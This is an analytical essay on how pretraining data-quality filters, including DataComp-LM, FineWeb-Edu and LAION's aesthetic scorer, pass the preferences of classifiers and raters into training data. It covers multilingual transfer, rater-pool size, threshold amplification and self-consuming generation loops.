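AskLLM prompts a language model, here Mistral 7B, to assess whether a page is suitable for training. It agreed with people most often but produced a clearly worse model than the better classifiers did. The fastText classifiers that produced the best and worst models agreed with people about equally often. Higher agreement was associated with slightly better results on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and worse results on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Most tasks showed no visible relationship, even when the comparison was restricted to pages on which all three annotators agreed.

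AskLLM's high agreement with the annotators is less surprising given that the model and the annotators were answering nearly the same question. AskLLM's prompt has the model judge whether a page is well structured or informative, whether it teaches tasks such as writing letters, poems and emails, and whether it is free from harmful content. The question itself may have been the problem. FineWeb-Edu's prompt gives a language model a narrower question, and the resulting ratings do improve benchmark scores.

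Li and colleagues suggest that human curators may choose pages that are too similar, but they leave this for others to test. Another possible explanation is that they measured agreement with ROC-AUC, which covers the whole range of scores, while the filters in this experiment kept only about the top 15 percent of pages. Two filters can be equally good at ranking a recipe above a page of dial-in codes but select completely different decent pages for the top 15 percent.

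The study's evidence is narrower than its conclusion suggests. Nobody trained a filter on the human labels, and 499 pages would have been very few to train one on. The striking part of the result depends heavily on AskLLM, which differs from the classifiers in other ways, such as reading only the first 1,024 tokens of a page. AskLLM still beat using no quality filter, by 28.6 to 27.5 in the main comparison, so pages that people would approve of were not bad training data.

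These results count against the idea that raters' values pass straight into a model. A developer who chooses filters by benchmark score will drop one that closely matches its raters' judgments if another scores higher, and the raters' preferences then don't reach the model. But the study measured how useful human judgment was, and nobody compared the models' writing to see whether they had inherited it. A model trained on AskLLM's selection might well write more like the text the 16 annotators approved of, while doing worse at trivia.

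### What the classifier rewards

The classifier isn't a faithful copy of its reference set either. Nait Saada and colleagues explain why by working out what an ideal classifier of this type would do. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the high-quality reference set and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the ordinary web pages. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the best possible score is

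s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) turns this into r / (r + 1), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). The document ranking therefore depends only on r. A document can score well by being common in the reference set or rare on the web.

Take two invented pages. Page A explains how tides work, and page B answers a question about a spreadsheet formula step by step.

| | Page A | Page B |
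|---|---|---|
| Similar documents per million in the reference set | 60 | 20 |
| Similar documents per million web pages | 30 | 1 |
| Ratio r | 2 | 20 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Text like page A is three times as common in the reference set as text like page B, but page B scores higher because text like it is so rare on the web. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would keep only page B. Web text that resembled the reference set as a whole would include more pages like A than like B.

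A real classifier only approximates this ideal, but the ratio helps explain why strict filtering can make a model worse at predicting the reference set. ARC-Easy was the only reference set Nait Saada and colleagues tried where stricter filtering kept helping.

To see which documents caused this, they sorted KnowledgePile, a reference set of about a million documents, into tenths by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and sharply worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The classifier in effect filtered the reference set too, favouring the part that least resembles the web.

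The top tenth of KnowledgePile was closer to ARC-Easy's questions in embedding space than the lower tenths were. When Nait Saada and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on the top tenth, its ARC-Easy score improved, but the same number of tokens from the whole set did not improve it. They also tried a rival method that picks web pages so that their mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca, another collection of AI-written instructions and answers, this method produced a model that predicted the reference set better but did worse on the benchmark, so matching the reference set more closely did not make a better filter.

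The classifier learns whatever distinguishes Reddit voters' favourites from ordinary web pages, and some of that may have nothing to do with why they voted. It can also miss qualities they did vote for. Suppose the voters value humour and patient explanation equally. If jokes are common on the web and patient explanations are rare, the classifier will learn to favour the explanations and give little weight to the jokes.

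Nait Saada and colleagues also question whether the scores measure quality at all. They reason that if one set of text is truly cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set may learn faster and predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This largely held when they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they sorted web pages into bands by a classifier's score. Models trained on middling pages predicted the top 5 percent better than models trained on that top 5 percent. They suggest that the middling pages may be more varied, and conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages rather than by finding a small set of excellent ones.

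### Short pages, news and code

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two sets of training examples, including features its developers never considered. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference set favoured short documents, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. Training it on OpenOrca documents of different lengths didn't remove this preference, which disappeared only when they chose ordinary web pages of similar length for the comparison set. A classifier with KnowledgePile as its reference set didn't favour short documents.

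They did not run this test on the DataComp-LM classifier. Its positive examples are also instructions and answers, so it could have learned a similar tendency, but the half of those examples that comes from Reddit might affect it differently.

Li and colleagues tried to keep the classifier from learning cues unrelated to quality, though such precautions work only for cues that someone has noticed. Before using Wikipedia as a reference set, they deleted the section titles "See Also" and "References", because nine in ten articles contain at least one of them and the classifier could have learned to look for those words. They also suspected that menus and other text repeated across pages would mislead it, and thought the software they had used to extract its ordinary web examples might have helped by removing more of this text.

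The format of the reference set is a harder cue to remove, because Li and colleagues chose it on purpose. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier following the DataComp-LM recipe and examined the pages with the highest and lowest scores. Many pages that the classifier gave a 0 percent chance of being high quality were well-formed, particularly those resembling news articles. One listed what fashion and cosmetics companies had donated during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many pages that scored 100 percent were meaningless strings of symbols.

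The ratio helps explain the news result. If text like a given news report makes up 50 of every million web pages but only 0.1 of every million reference documents, its ideal score is 0.002, however well it is written. Seo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that news is common on the web and almost absent from collections of questions and answers. The classifier's negative examples are a random sample of the web, so they include plenty of good writing, which the classifier learns to score lower.

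GPT-3's filter, by contrast, tended to favor news, because its reference set contained a lot of British and American journalism. The same article could therefore pass one "quality" filter and fail another, even though no one had decided in either case whether models should be trained on news.

Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier scored this noise highly because OpenHermes contains a good deal of code and mathematics, and a classifier this simple can't tell real code from random symbols. That is plausible but untested. They picked their examples from the two ends of the scale, don't report how common such cases are, and were promoting a competing filter. The examples show that the classifier can make these mistakes, but not how much news it removes.

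Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured model performance on code in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They compared the DataComp-LM classifier with a method that ignores quality and picks pages whose embeddings differ most from those already chosen. They used each method to select 40 percent of a web collection and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on the selected pages. The last column shows how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of code, so lower is better.

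| How they selected web pages | Accuracy on seven language tests | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| Most varied pages | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |

The classifier did best on the language tests but worse than varied selection on code. The gap on code was much smaller, but still present, when a separate code collection made up 30 percent of the training data. Ma and colleagues conclude that quality filtering disproportionately excludes code. Their figures support a weaker claim, since the classifier's selection did better on code than a random sample did. Varied selection probably finds more code than the web average, and the classifier finds less than varied selection does. A developer who looked only at the language tests would not see this difference.

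### Models that use the filter or a relative of it

Developers have adopted both the DataComp-LM classifier and its recipe. Ma and colleagues describe the classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl. It is one of three classifiers used to build NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset and one of two used for GneissWeb, which IBM used to train its open Granite models. To be included in GneissWeb, a page must score high enough on either classifier and pass a check on either its readability or how it breaks up into tokens. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained GneissWeb's second classifier mainly on AI-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, so a page that reads nothing like a forum answer can still qualify through that classifier.

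Li and colleagues list the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2 among the projects that built on their benchmark or filtering methods. For *Olmo 3*, the institute trained its own fastText quality classifier. It ranked pages within each topic, so a classifier that prefers science can't by itself exclude pages about sport. But it did not divide pages by format. If the classifier has a similar preference for answers over articles, a match report would still rank below a question and answer about the same match.

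By late 2026, developers of newer filters were also using the DataComp-LM classifier as a standard for comparison. The AI company Reflection compared it with its own classifier, which learned from a language model's labels. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, models trained on data selected by the older classifier needed about 1.35 times as much computing power as models trained on Reflection's selection to predict general web text equally well. Reflection also measured how well its classifier agreed with the language model that supplied the labels, using ROC-AUC, the same statistic as the study with 16 annotators. Its main test was training models on the selected data.

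## English standards of quality applied to other languages

Developers designed the best-known text filters for English, and most filters for other languages are based on the same idea of quality. Good examples and people to rate them are scarcer outside English. FineWeb 2, Hugging Face's multilingual web collection, covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script, but its developers cleaned it with handwritten rules alone. Several teams have since built learned filters for it without collecting new human judgments in each language.

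### How a filter crosses into another language

Most of these filters rely on a multilingual embedding, which places a text and its translation close together, so a scorer fitted to English embeddings can score a French page with the same weights. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) fitted a scorer to the English examples behind the DataComp-LM classifier and used it to select French, German and Chinese pages. Reddit users who had voted for simple explanations in English therefore helped to choose training data in those languages. Models trained on a single language improved by 2 to 4 percent.

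Developers can also translate the reference set. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) describes FineWeb2-HQ, a version of FineWeb 2 whose filtering was meant to favor structured text that is rich in knowledge. The examples of good text used for this filtering include MMLU questions translated from English.

Other teams translate Greek pages into English, score the translations with an English classifier, and train a new scorer on the Greek originals paired with those scores. Some instead give the English rating prompt to a multilingual language model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German filter for which Llama 3.3 rated 500,000 German pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Neither method requires a Greek or German speaker to judge a page.

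### Fifteen colleagues and 511 pages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, checked the borrowed standard against human ratings before using it. They took 511 English pages from the sample that Llama 3 had rated for FineWeb-Edu, with 100 pages for each score from 0 to 4 and the 11 available with a score of 5. Fifteen colleagues from the researchers' lab, some of them authors of the paper, rated the pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt as instructions. Fourteen had degrees in computing, mathematics or physics, and one had studied English and German.

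Each page got three ratings, for a total of 1,533 ratings. The raters first attended a training session because some people in a pilot had misunderstood the written instructions. At least two of the three raters gave the same score on 78.5 percent of pages, compared with the 44 percent expected if they had picked scores at random. On 14 percent of pages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart on the scale from 0 to 5, so the raters disagreed about whether the page reached FineWeb-Edu's minimum of 3.

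The team then translated the pages into 35 European languages, using DeepL for 22 and GPT-4o for the other 13. Each translation kept the score of its English original. This produced about 17,500 test documents, though people had rated only the English pages.

Twelve language models scored the translations, following the English prompt and answering in English. Ali and colleagues compared the models' scores with the human scores by rank correlation, which was strongest for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 tended to score pages a point too high, so it seldom matched the exact human score, but it ranked the pages in roughly the same order as the human raters did.

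The researchers chose Gemma, Mistral and Llama models and had them rate up to 500,000 real web pages in each language, about 14 million in total. They trained small scorers on a sample of those ratings. The scorers' rank correlations with the human ratings averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 across the 35 languages. The correlations were noticeably weaker for Irish, Maltese and Basque, which probably had little text in the embedding model's training data.

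To pass the final filter, a page had to rank above a set percentile on all three scorers. With the cut-off at the 60th percentile, the filter kept 4.8 percent more text than FineWeb 2's handwritten rules, and benchmark results across 13 languages were 4.6 percent better. At the 70th percentile, it kept 15.8 percent less text and results were 7.2 percent better. The benchmark gains are relative changes in the probability that a model gives to the right answer, not percentage points of accuracy.

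The 15 colleagues had limited influence because they only helped to choose which language models would rate the pages. The three chosen models ranked pages similarly (a correlation of 0.83), so different people might well have picked the same ones.

The choice of test pages is a bigger weakness. A Latvian translation of an English science lesson can show whether a model understands Latvian, but not whether it recognises what a Latvian teacher would find useful. Ali and colleagues list the translation as a limitation and explain that labelling pages by hand in every language was not feasible. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for this kind of work, which covers whether researchers ran a human evaluation for each language and considered cultural bias among the raters.

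### Two attempts to cover a hundred languages

In 2026, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, published two studies of filters that cover more than 100 languages. The first, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), extended the FineWeb2-HQ method. The researchers sampled 100,000 good examples per language, where enough existed, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the pages that each filter selected. The last column of the table is relevant to the discussion of sampling below.

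| Language | No learned filter | Filter trained on that language | Filter trained on many languages | Single-language filter, new random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Spanish | 36.3% | 37.5% | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% | 41.8% |
| Arabic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.6% | 37.3% |

The multilingual filter did best in three of the four languages. The 1.2-point gain for French reported in the paper's abstract comes from comparing a multilingual filter that kept 15 percent of pages with a French filter that kept 10 percent. When both kept 10 percent, the French filter did slightly better.

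The method also has an advantage on the benchmarks, because the good examples include questions from translated MMLU and from Include, a test of regional knowledge, and both count towards the averages.

Turki and colleagues tested whether a filter could work on French without being trained on it. A classifier trained on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as the French classifier did (a rank correlation of 0.88), and the resulting model scored 41.5 percent. Surprisingly, the rankings of a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan matched the French classifier's less closely (0.71). The researchers suggest that it learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But they had also given it a larger reference set, with added chats and Wikipedia text. With that larger set, even a Romance classifier trained partly on French reached only 0.78, compared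 with 0.89 with the smaller set. Leaving out French therefore explains less than half of the drop from 0.89 to 0.71.

Transfer was weakest from Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, at 0.72 with the smaller reference set and 0.63 with the larger one. In Arabic, a single-language filter did no better than no filter, and the larger reference set did not help.

It is also unclear what the classifiers detect when they work in other languages. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that they may be detecting layouts that Wikipedia articles and instruction datasets share across languages, rather than anything deeper about quality.

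The second study, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026), carried over scores instead of examples. A language model translated about 5 million pages in 100 languages into English, and the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers scored the translations. Adding another million English pages gave about 6 million training examples. The resulting filters performed about as well as Turki and colleagues' multilingual filter. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.2 percent with the FineWeb-Edu version, 53.4 percent with either the DataComp-LM version or Turki and colleagues' filter, and 52.9 percent with no learned filter. These models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the filters affected only the last 63 billion, which may be why the differences are so small.

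Languages missing from the classifier's training data got lower scores overall. A single threshold for all languages would therefore favour those in the training data, much as CLIP filtering favours English captions. Sabolčec and colleagues avoid this by keeping the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages in each language.

### What a new random sample changes

Turki and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on which examples the classifier was trained on. Retraining the French filter on a new random sample lowered the resulting model's average accuracy by 0.8 points, while keeping the filter and changing only the random seed for training the language model lowered it by 0.3 points. They conclude that the classifier's sample is the main source of instability.

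The French result is weak evidence for this. Nearly all of the drop came from one test, XWinograd, where accuracy fell from 65.1 to 59.0 percent. All the French scores reported for that test are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so the model got five fewer questions right with the new sample and two fewer with the new seed. The researchers also did only one rerun of each kind.

The Spanish result is more persuasive. A new sample raised average accuracy by 0.8 points, with gains on five of the seven tests. That is about four-fifths of the multilingual filter's gain, so chance in choosing the examples could explain much of the apparent benefit of adding other languages. The changes in Chinese and Arabic were smaller, at 0.1 and 0.3 points. The team does not report a new training seed for Spanish, so the claim that sampling matters more than training randomness is plausible but rests on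 very few runs.

If samples of around 100,000 examples can change results this much, smaller samples are a greater concern. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so estimates from 1,000 labelled pages would be about ten times as noisy as estimates from 100,000. Benchmark scores need not vary ten times as much, because many pages are far from the threshold, but chance could largely determine which borderline pages are kept.

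Drawing new samples of pages can't reveal the effect of using a small pool of raters. If one person supplied all the labels, every new sample reflects that person's taste, so the results may look stable even though another rater would have chosen differently. Adding more pages reduces sampling error, but only adding more raters can dilute an individual's preferences.

### Volunteers as local raters

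An obvious remedy is to ask speakers of each language to judge the text. Hugging Face began doing this in 2024 with FineWeb-C, which asked volunteers to rate the educational value of pages from FineWeb 2. The company reasoned that, in many languages, language models label poorly or nobody has the data to check them. By July 2025, 465 people had contributed 58,185 labels in 122 languages, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025).

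A few volunteers did much of the labeling. The ten most active supplied 30 percent of all the labels, while 368 people gave fewer than 100 each. Hugging Face's *fineweb-c* documentation lists 90 combinations of language and script with at least ten completed pages, and 26 of them had only one rater. In at least 15 of the 28 combinations that reached the 1,000-page target, one person supplied more than 90 percent of the labels.

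| Language | Completed pages | Volunteers | Labels from the most active volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Malay | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Japanese | 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,000 | 3 | 98% |
| Cantonese | 1,000 | 7 | 92% |
| Swedish | 1,000 | 8 | 47% |
| Korean | 639 | 12 | 34% |
| Vietnamese | 1,000 | 11 | 32% |

For most of these languages, the project replaced an AI model's judgment with one volunteer's. A Japanese filter built on FineWeb-C would have a far narrower rater pool than even LAION's aesthetic predictor, which relied on Discord volunteers. Not every rater is clearly local, either. One person labelled all the pages in Bavarian, Palatine German and Middle High German, a language that has had no native speakers for centuries.

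Hugging Face has not published how often the volunteers agreed about educational value, leaving users of the data to calculate it. Agreement cannot be calculated where there was only one rater. Vietnamese would be a good place to start, since its 1,000 pages have 2,869 labels. Two volunteers each labelled nearly all of the 442 completed pages in Bashkir, a language of Russia, so their ratings could also be compared directly.

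Hugging Face announced a small classifier trained on the labels that removes low-quality Danish and Swedish pages with a precision (the share of flagged pages that are low-quality) above 90 percent. But removing bad pages is easier than choosing the most educational ones, and raters from different backgrounds probably disagree less about which pages are bad.

No published study appears to compare a FineWeb-C classifier with one trained on a language model's labels for the same pages. That comparison would test the remedy by showing whether local raters change what a filter keeps. Hugging Face has returned to model labels for a newer dataset, *FinePDFs-Edu*, which contains educational PDFs in 69 languages. A Qwen model supplied the ratings.

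### What one school tradition might leave out

Even a perfect panel of local raters would still have to answer the same question. FineWeb-Edu's prompt uses an American term, "grade school", but doesn't specify a curriculum, so each rater has to supply one. A Moroccan teacher might include religious commentary that an American-trained model treats as off-topic. A German teacher might include material for apprentices, which is easy to miss because the prompt focuses on young pupils.

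There is some evidence that educational text isn't interchangeable between countries. Seto and colleagues compared Chinese educational pages with English ones that they had translated into Chinese. Developers had selected both collections in much the same way. Models trained on the translated pages scored at least about 1 percentage point lower on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese. Seto and colleagues attribute this to topics that the English pages cover less. A filter that chooses among pages written in Chinese should lose less, because those pages include local subjects.

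Sabolčec and colleagues found little sign of this kind of loss in the models they tested. On CulturalBench, which asks about customs and everyday life in many countries, the model trained with their translation-based filter scored 61.6 percent, against 61.4 percent for Turki and colleagues' filter. With a version of the classifier that had learned only from English pages, the score was 59.3 percent. So exposing the classifier to other languages may help, even when all the quality scores it learns from come from English.

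The researchers conclude that adapting the filter adds no cultural bias as long as the English original has none. But whether the original is unbiased is the main point in dispute, and they assume it is by calling the FineWeb-Edu prompt culture-neutral. Their cultural tests also compare one learned filter with another. They didn't train a model on unfiltered pages for the same final stage, so the scores don't measure how much local knowledge the filtering itself removes.

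Audits of English filters have measured which topics, dialects or regions they drop, but no published audit appears to do the same for these filters on non-English text. The closest evidence is a handful of French pages that Turki and colleagues picked because two classifiers ranked them very differently. The classifier trained on other Romance languages ranked a page of psalms 332 million places higher than the other classifier did, and a report on a French sprinter 304 million places lower. The researchers link this to a preference for formal, encyclopaedic text over everyday reporting.

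In another example, the multilingual classifier gave a near-perfect score to a school essay on poetry that the French classifier had scored at 0.13. The essay argues that poetry is an escape from reality, then that it represents reality, and concludes that it does both. This thesis-and-antithesis plan is standard in French schools, so a multilingual filter doesn't always penalise local traditions. But there is little to learn from the essay beyond its format, and the format may be the reason for the high score.

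One of the team's improvements deliberately penalizes local material. To help the classifier make finer distinctions, Turki and colleagues retrained it with well-written pages of middling score as bad examples. One was a French primary school's news page, with enrolment numbers, a newspaper collection and extra help for struggling pupils. They chose it as an illustration because it is fluent but "hyper-local, administrative, and transient". The new bad examples raised average accuracy in French from 40.9 to 41.7 percent, though none of the benchmarks tests knowledge of what happens in a particular school.

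## How much a strict threshold enlarges a small preference

A filter changes the balance between two groups by a factor that is easy to calculate:

(A / B after) = (A / B before) × (A's pass rate / B's pass rate)

In one test from their audit of CLIP filtering, Hong and colleagues had 3,070 images of faces labelled male and 2,444 labelled female, a ratio of 1.26. The filter kept 847 of the male faces and 608 of the female faces, so male faces passed 1.11 times as often as female faces. Multiplying 1.26 by 1.11 gives 1.39, the ratio of male to female faces among the images kept.

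The rule is arithmetic, so it holds whatever made the pass rates differ. When filters are applied one after another, their effects multiply. If a CLIP filter favours one group by a factor of 1.15 and an aesthetic scorer then favours it by 1.3, the combined factor is about 1.5. Small groups lose proportionally more. When everyone else passes twice as often, a very small group's share is roughly halved, while the share of a group that made up half the data falls to a third.

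### The same preference at four thresholds

Pass rates depend on the threshold as well as on the preference. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by d standard deviations. For a threshold t, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, the favoured group passes more often by a factor of

[1 − Φ(t − d/2)] / [1 − Φ(t + d/2)]

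where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies this to the keep rates that follow from the subset sizes Schuhmann published for LAION's aesthetic predictor.

| LAION cut-off | Keep rate | Advantage if d = 0.2 | Advantage if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 51% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 0.5% | 1.8 times | 4.4 times |
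| 6.5 | 0.026% | 2.1 times | 6.7 times |

With a gap of 0.2, a random image from the favoured group would outscore one from the other group only 56 percent of the time. At the cut-off used for Stable Diffusion, that gap would raise the favoured group from 50 to 56 percent of the data. In the 6.5 subset, the group's share would be 68 percent, or 87 percent with a gap of 0.5. The advantage grows with a stricter cut-off because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the middle, so the same small shift matters more far out.

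These ratios hardly depend on the groups' sizes, but they can change a lot if one group's scores are more spread out. If two groups have the same average score and one has a 10 percent wider spread, that group's items pass 1.1 times as often at a 25 percent keep rate and about 3.5 times as often at 0.026 percent. The calculation also assumes that the filter has a hard cut-off and that scores follow a bell curve even far from the average, where there are few items to test that assumption. Keeping some low-scoring items at random, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, reduces the effect.

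Real scores fit the model better than one might expect. Taylor and colleagues counted the artworks that passed at two cut-offs, so we can see what happened as the threshold rose. The "implied gap" below is the distance between the means of two bell curves of equal spread that would produce the observed pass rates.

| Groups compared | Advantage at 6 | Advantage at 6.5 | Implied gap at 6 | Implied gap at 6.5 |
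|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits over landscapes (WikiArt) | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Realism over cubism (WikiArt) | 4.1 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| European paintings over photographs (Metropolitan Museum) | 2.6 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| American Wing over Asian art (Metropolitan Museum) | 0.95 | 2.0 | −0.02 | 0.2 |

In the first three rows, the advantage grows while the implied gap barely changes, as the model predicts. The last row does not fit the model. Asian art has a slightly higher median score than the American Wing and passes slightly more often at 6, but the American Wing passes twice as often at 6.5. Anyone who audited this filter only at 6 would have picked the wrong department as the favourite.

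### How many raters it takes to cancel a quirk

A gap between two groups' scores may reflect a taste that nearly everyone has, or it may come from the particular people who did the rating. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, one of several psychology papers that separate these two parts, treats high agreement between people as a sign of shared taste and low agreement as a sign of private taste.

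Averaging reduces the private part. If individual ratings of an item scatter around the population's average with variance σ², the mean of n independent raters has variance

σ² / n

so four times as many raters halve the typical error. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* gives a sense of the scale. People's beauty ratings of the same images had an average correlation with one another of only 0.40, yet when the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.976. A standard formula links the two kinds of figure. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the correlation between the averages of two panels of n people is

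n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If two individual raters' scores correlate at r = 0.40, the average scores of two ten-person panels would correlate at 0.87. LAION's contest photographs had an average of 210 votes each, and the average scores of two panels of that size would correlate at 0.99. Most of LAION's AI-made pictures and logos had only one rating, so a different rater could have changed their labels considerably.

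Private taste is also fairly stable. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the same faces twice. Each person's two sets of dominance ratings correlated at 0.62, while different people's ratings correlated at only 0.37. Much of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between people rather than carelessness, and a scorer can learn those differences.

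This is why having the same people rate more items doesn't help much. Suppose people differ in how much they like fantasy art, with variance τ², and each of n raters scores m fantasy pictures with leftover noise of variance σ². The pool's estimated liking for fantasy art then has variance

τ² / n + σ² / (n × m)

Having each rater judge more pictures shrinks only the second term. With 50 raters, τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, going from 100 pictures each to 1,000 lowers the variance from 0.0208 to 0.0201. Doubling the number of raters halves the variance. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly recommends more annotators per item, based on simulations that draw on real rating data. Researchers who ignore how the same annotators behave across items get p-values that are much too low.

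A rater pool averages out individual quirks less well when some people rate far more than others. A core of 50 volunteers gave most of the Discord ratings, so the full pool of 294 averages out quirks no better than about 65 equally active people would. This equivalent number is calculated as one divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the ratings.

Small chance differences in who joins the rater pool can matter when the threshold is strict. The figures here assume that people's liking for a style varies as much as the filter's scores do. Nobody has measured this for LAION, so they are only illustrative. A pool of 25 raters would typically misjudge the style by 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and a pool of four by 0.5, which are the two gaps in the threshold table. For 65 raters the typical error is 0.12, enough for an advantage of about 1.2 at Stable Diffusion's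 cut-off and 1.6 at 6.5. The effect on LAION's finished predictor was probably smaller, because the Discord ratings were only about a third of its labels.

None of this removes a preference that the whole pool shares. Adding a thousand raters from the same Discord server would only make the filter favour it more consistently. Split-half correlations can't detect the preference either, because both halves share it.

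### When a model's own output goes through the filter again

Filtering once enlarges a preference once, but the selection can repeat with each new model. People share the AI-made pictures they like on the web, and developers collect those pictures to train the next model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if this continues. They point out that LAION's aesthetic subsets already contain AI-made images selected by a scorer trained on people's ratings of AI-made images.

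In their model, a generator makes K pictures and a user picks one, choosing picture x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is the reward, a number for how much users like it. The next generator trains on the picks. When K is large, each kind of picture changes its share by a simple factor:

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

The pass-rate rule applies here too, with a ratio of e^(reward gap) in every round. If the gap is 0.2, users prefer the favoured kind in 55 percent of direct comparisons, and that kind gains by a factor of 1.22 per round and 7.4 over ten rounds. If users choose between only two pictures, the factor is about 1.1 per round and 2.7 over ten.

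Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward the first generator can reach. The gain therefore depends on variety, and selection uses the variety up. Reward climbs towards its maximum and its variance falls to zero. Pictures tied for the top reward keep their original proportions and everything else disappears, so the outcome is less bleak if users are indifferent among many kinds of picture.

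The proof requires strong conditions: users' taste stays fixed, each generator reproduces its training data perfectly, and the first generator already makes some pictures at or very near the top reward. Lower-scoring pictures disappear completely only if training also uses nothing but selected AI output.

The researchers illustrated the result with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed into aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still became steadily more uneven, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others.

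If a share α of every round's training data comes from a fixed real collection, no group can fall below α times its share of that collection. With α at two-thirds, a group that makes up 3 percent of the real data keeps at least 2 percent. In the example with pairs and a gap of 0.2, an evenly split real collection would keep the favoured kind at about 51 percent, where it would otherwise take over. The CIFAR-10 classes also stayed roughly even when two-thirds of the data was real, and the average reward still rose somewhat.

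Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the process settles at a single stable mix if the share of real data exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of pictures in each choice. Ferbach and colleagues require the same share to prove a limit on how far the generator can drift. Image generators commonly offer four pictures, which puts the threshold at 75 percent. A smaller share may be enough in practice, since the condition hasn't been shown to be necessary. Real data is weaker protection against sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not defend a generator against maliciously chosen pictures.

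Recycling without selection appears much less dangerous. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's text without selecting the better outputs. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew noticeably stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits grew reliably stronger only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its latest outputs to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. That is some reassurance, because a developer who pretrains a new model also starts afresh, but the experiment did not include the kind of quality filter used to select pretraining data.

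### Loops with raters who disagree

Variety can disappear even when raters disagree. Zhao and colleagues treat individual differences as random scatter around a common reward. Without real data, the generator still converges on whatever has the highest average appeal, and the result is unstable. If two styles are nearly tied, a small change in the rewards can decide which one takes over, so a different handful of raters could change the outcome.

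Variety can survive if distinct groups take turns selecting. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two tastes, with one chosen at random for each selection. If the tastes differ enough, both persist in the output, each with a share close to its share of the selections.

Their own experiment on CIFAR-10 is less encouraging for minorities. With two tastes in equal proportion, retraining produced a spread of classes equivalent to about three equally common ones. With a 70–30 split, the reported spread implies that more than 99 percent of pictures were in one class, so the smaller taste got far less than 30 percent of the output. The theory allows for this when pictures favoured by one taste also earn some reward under the other, but the result means that even a sizeable minority of raters can't count on proportional treatment.

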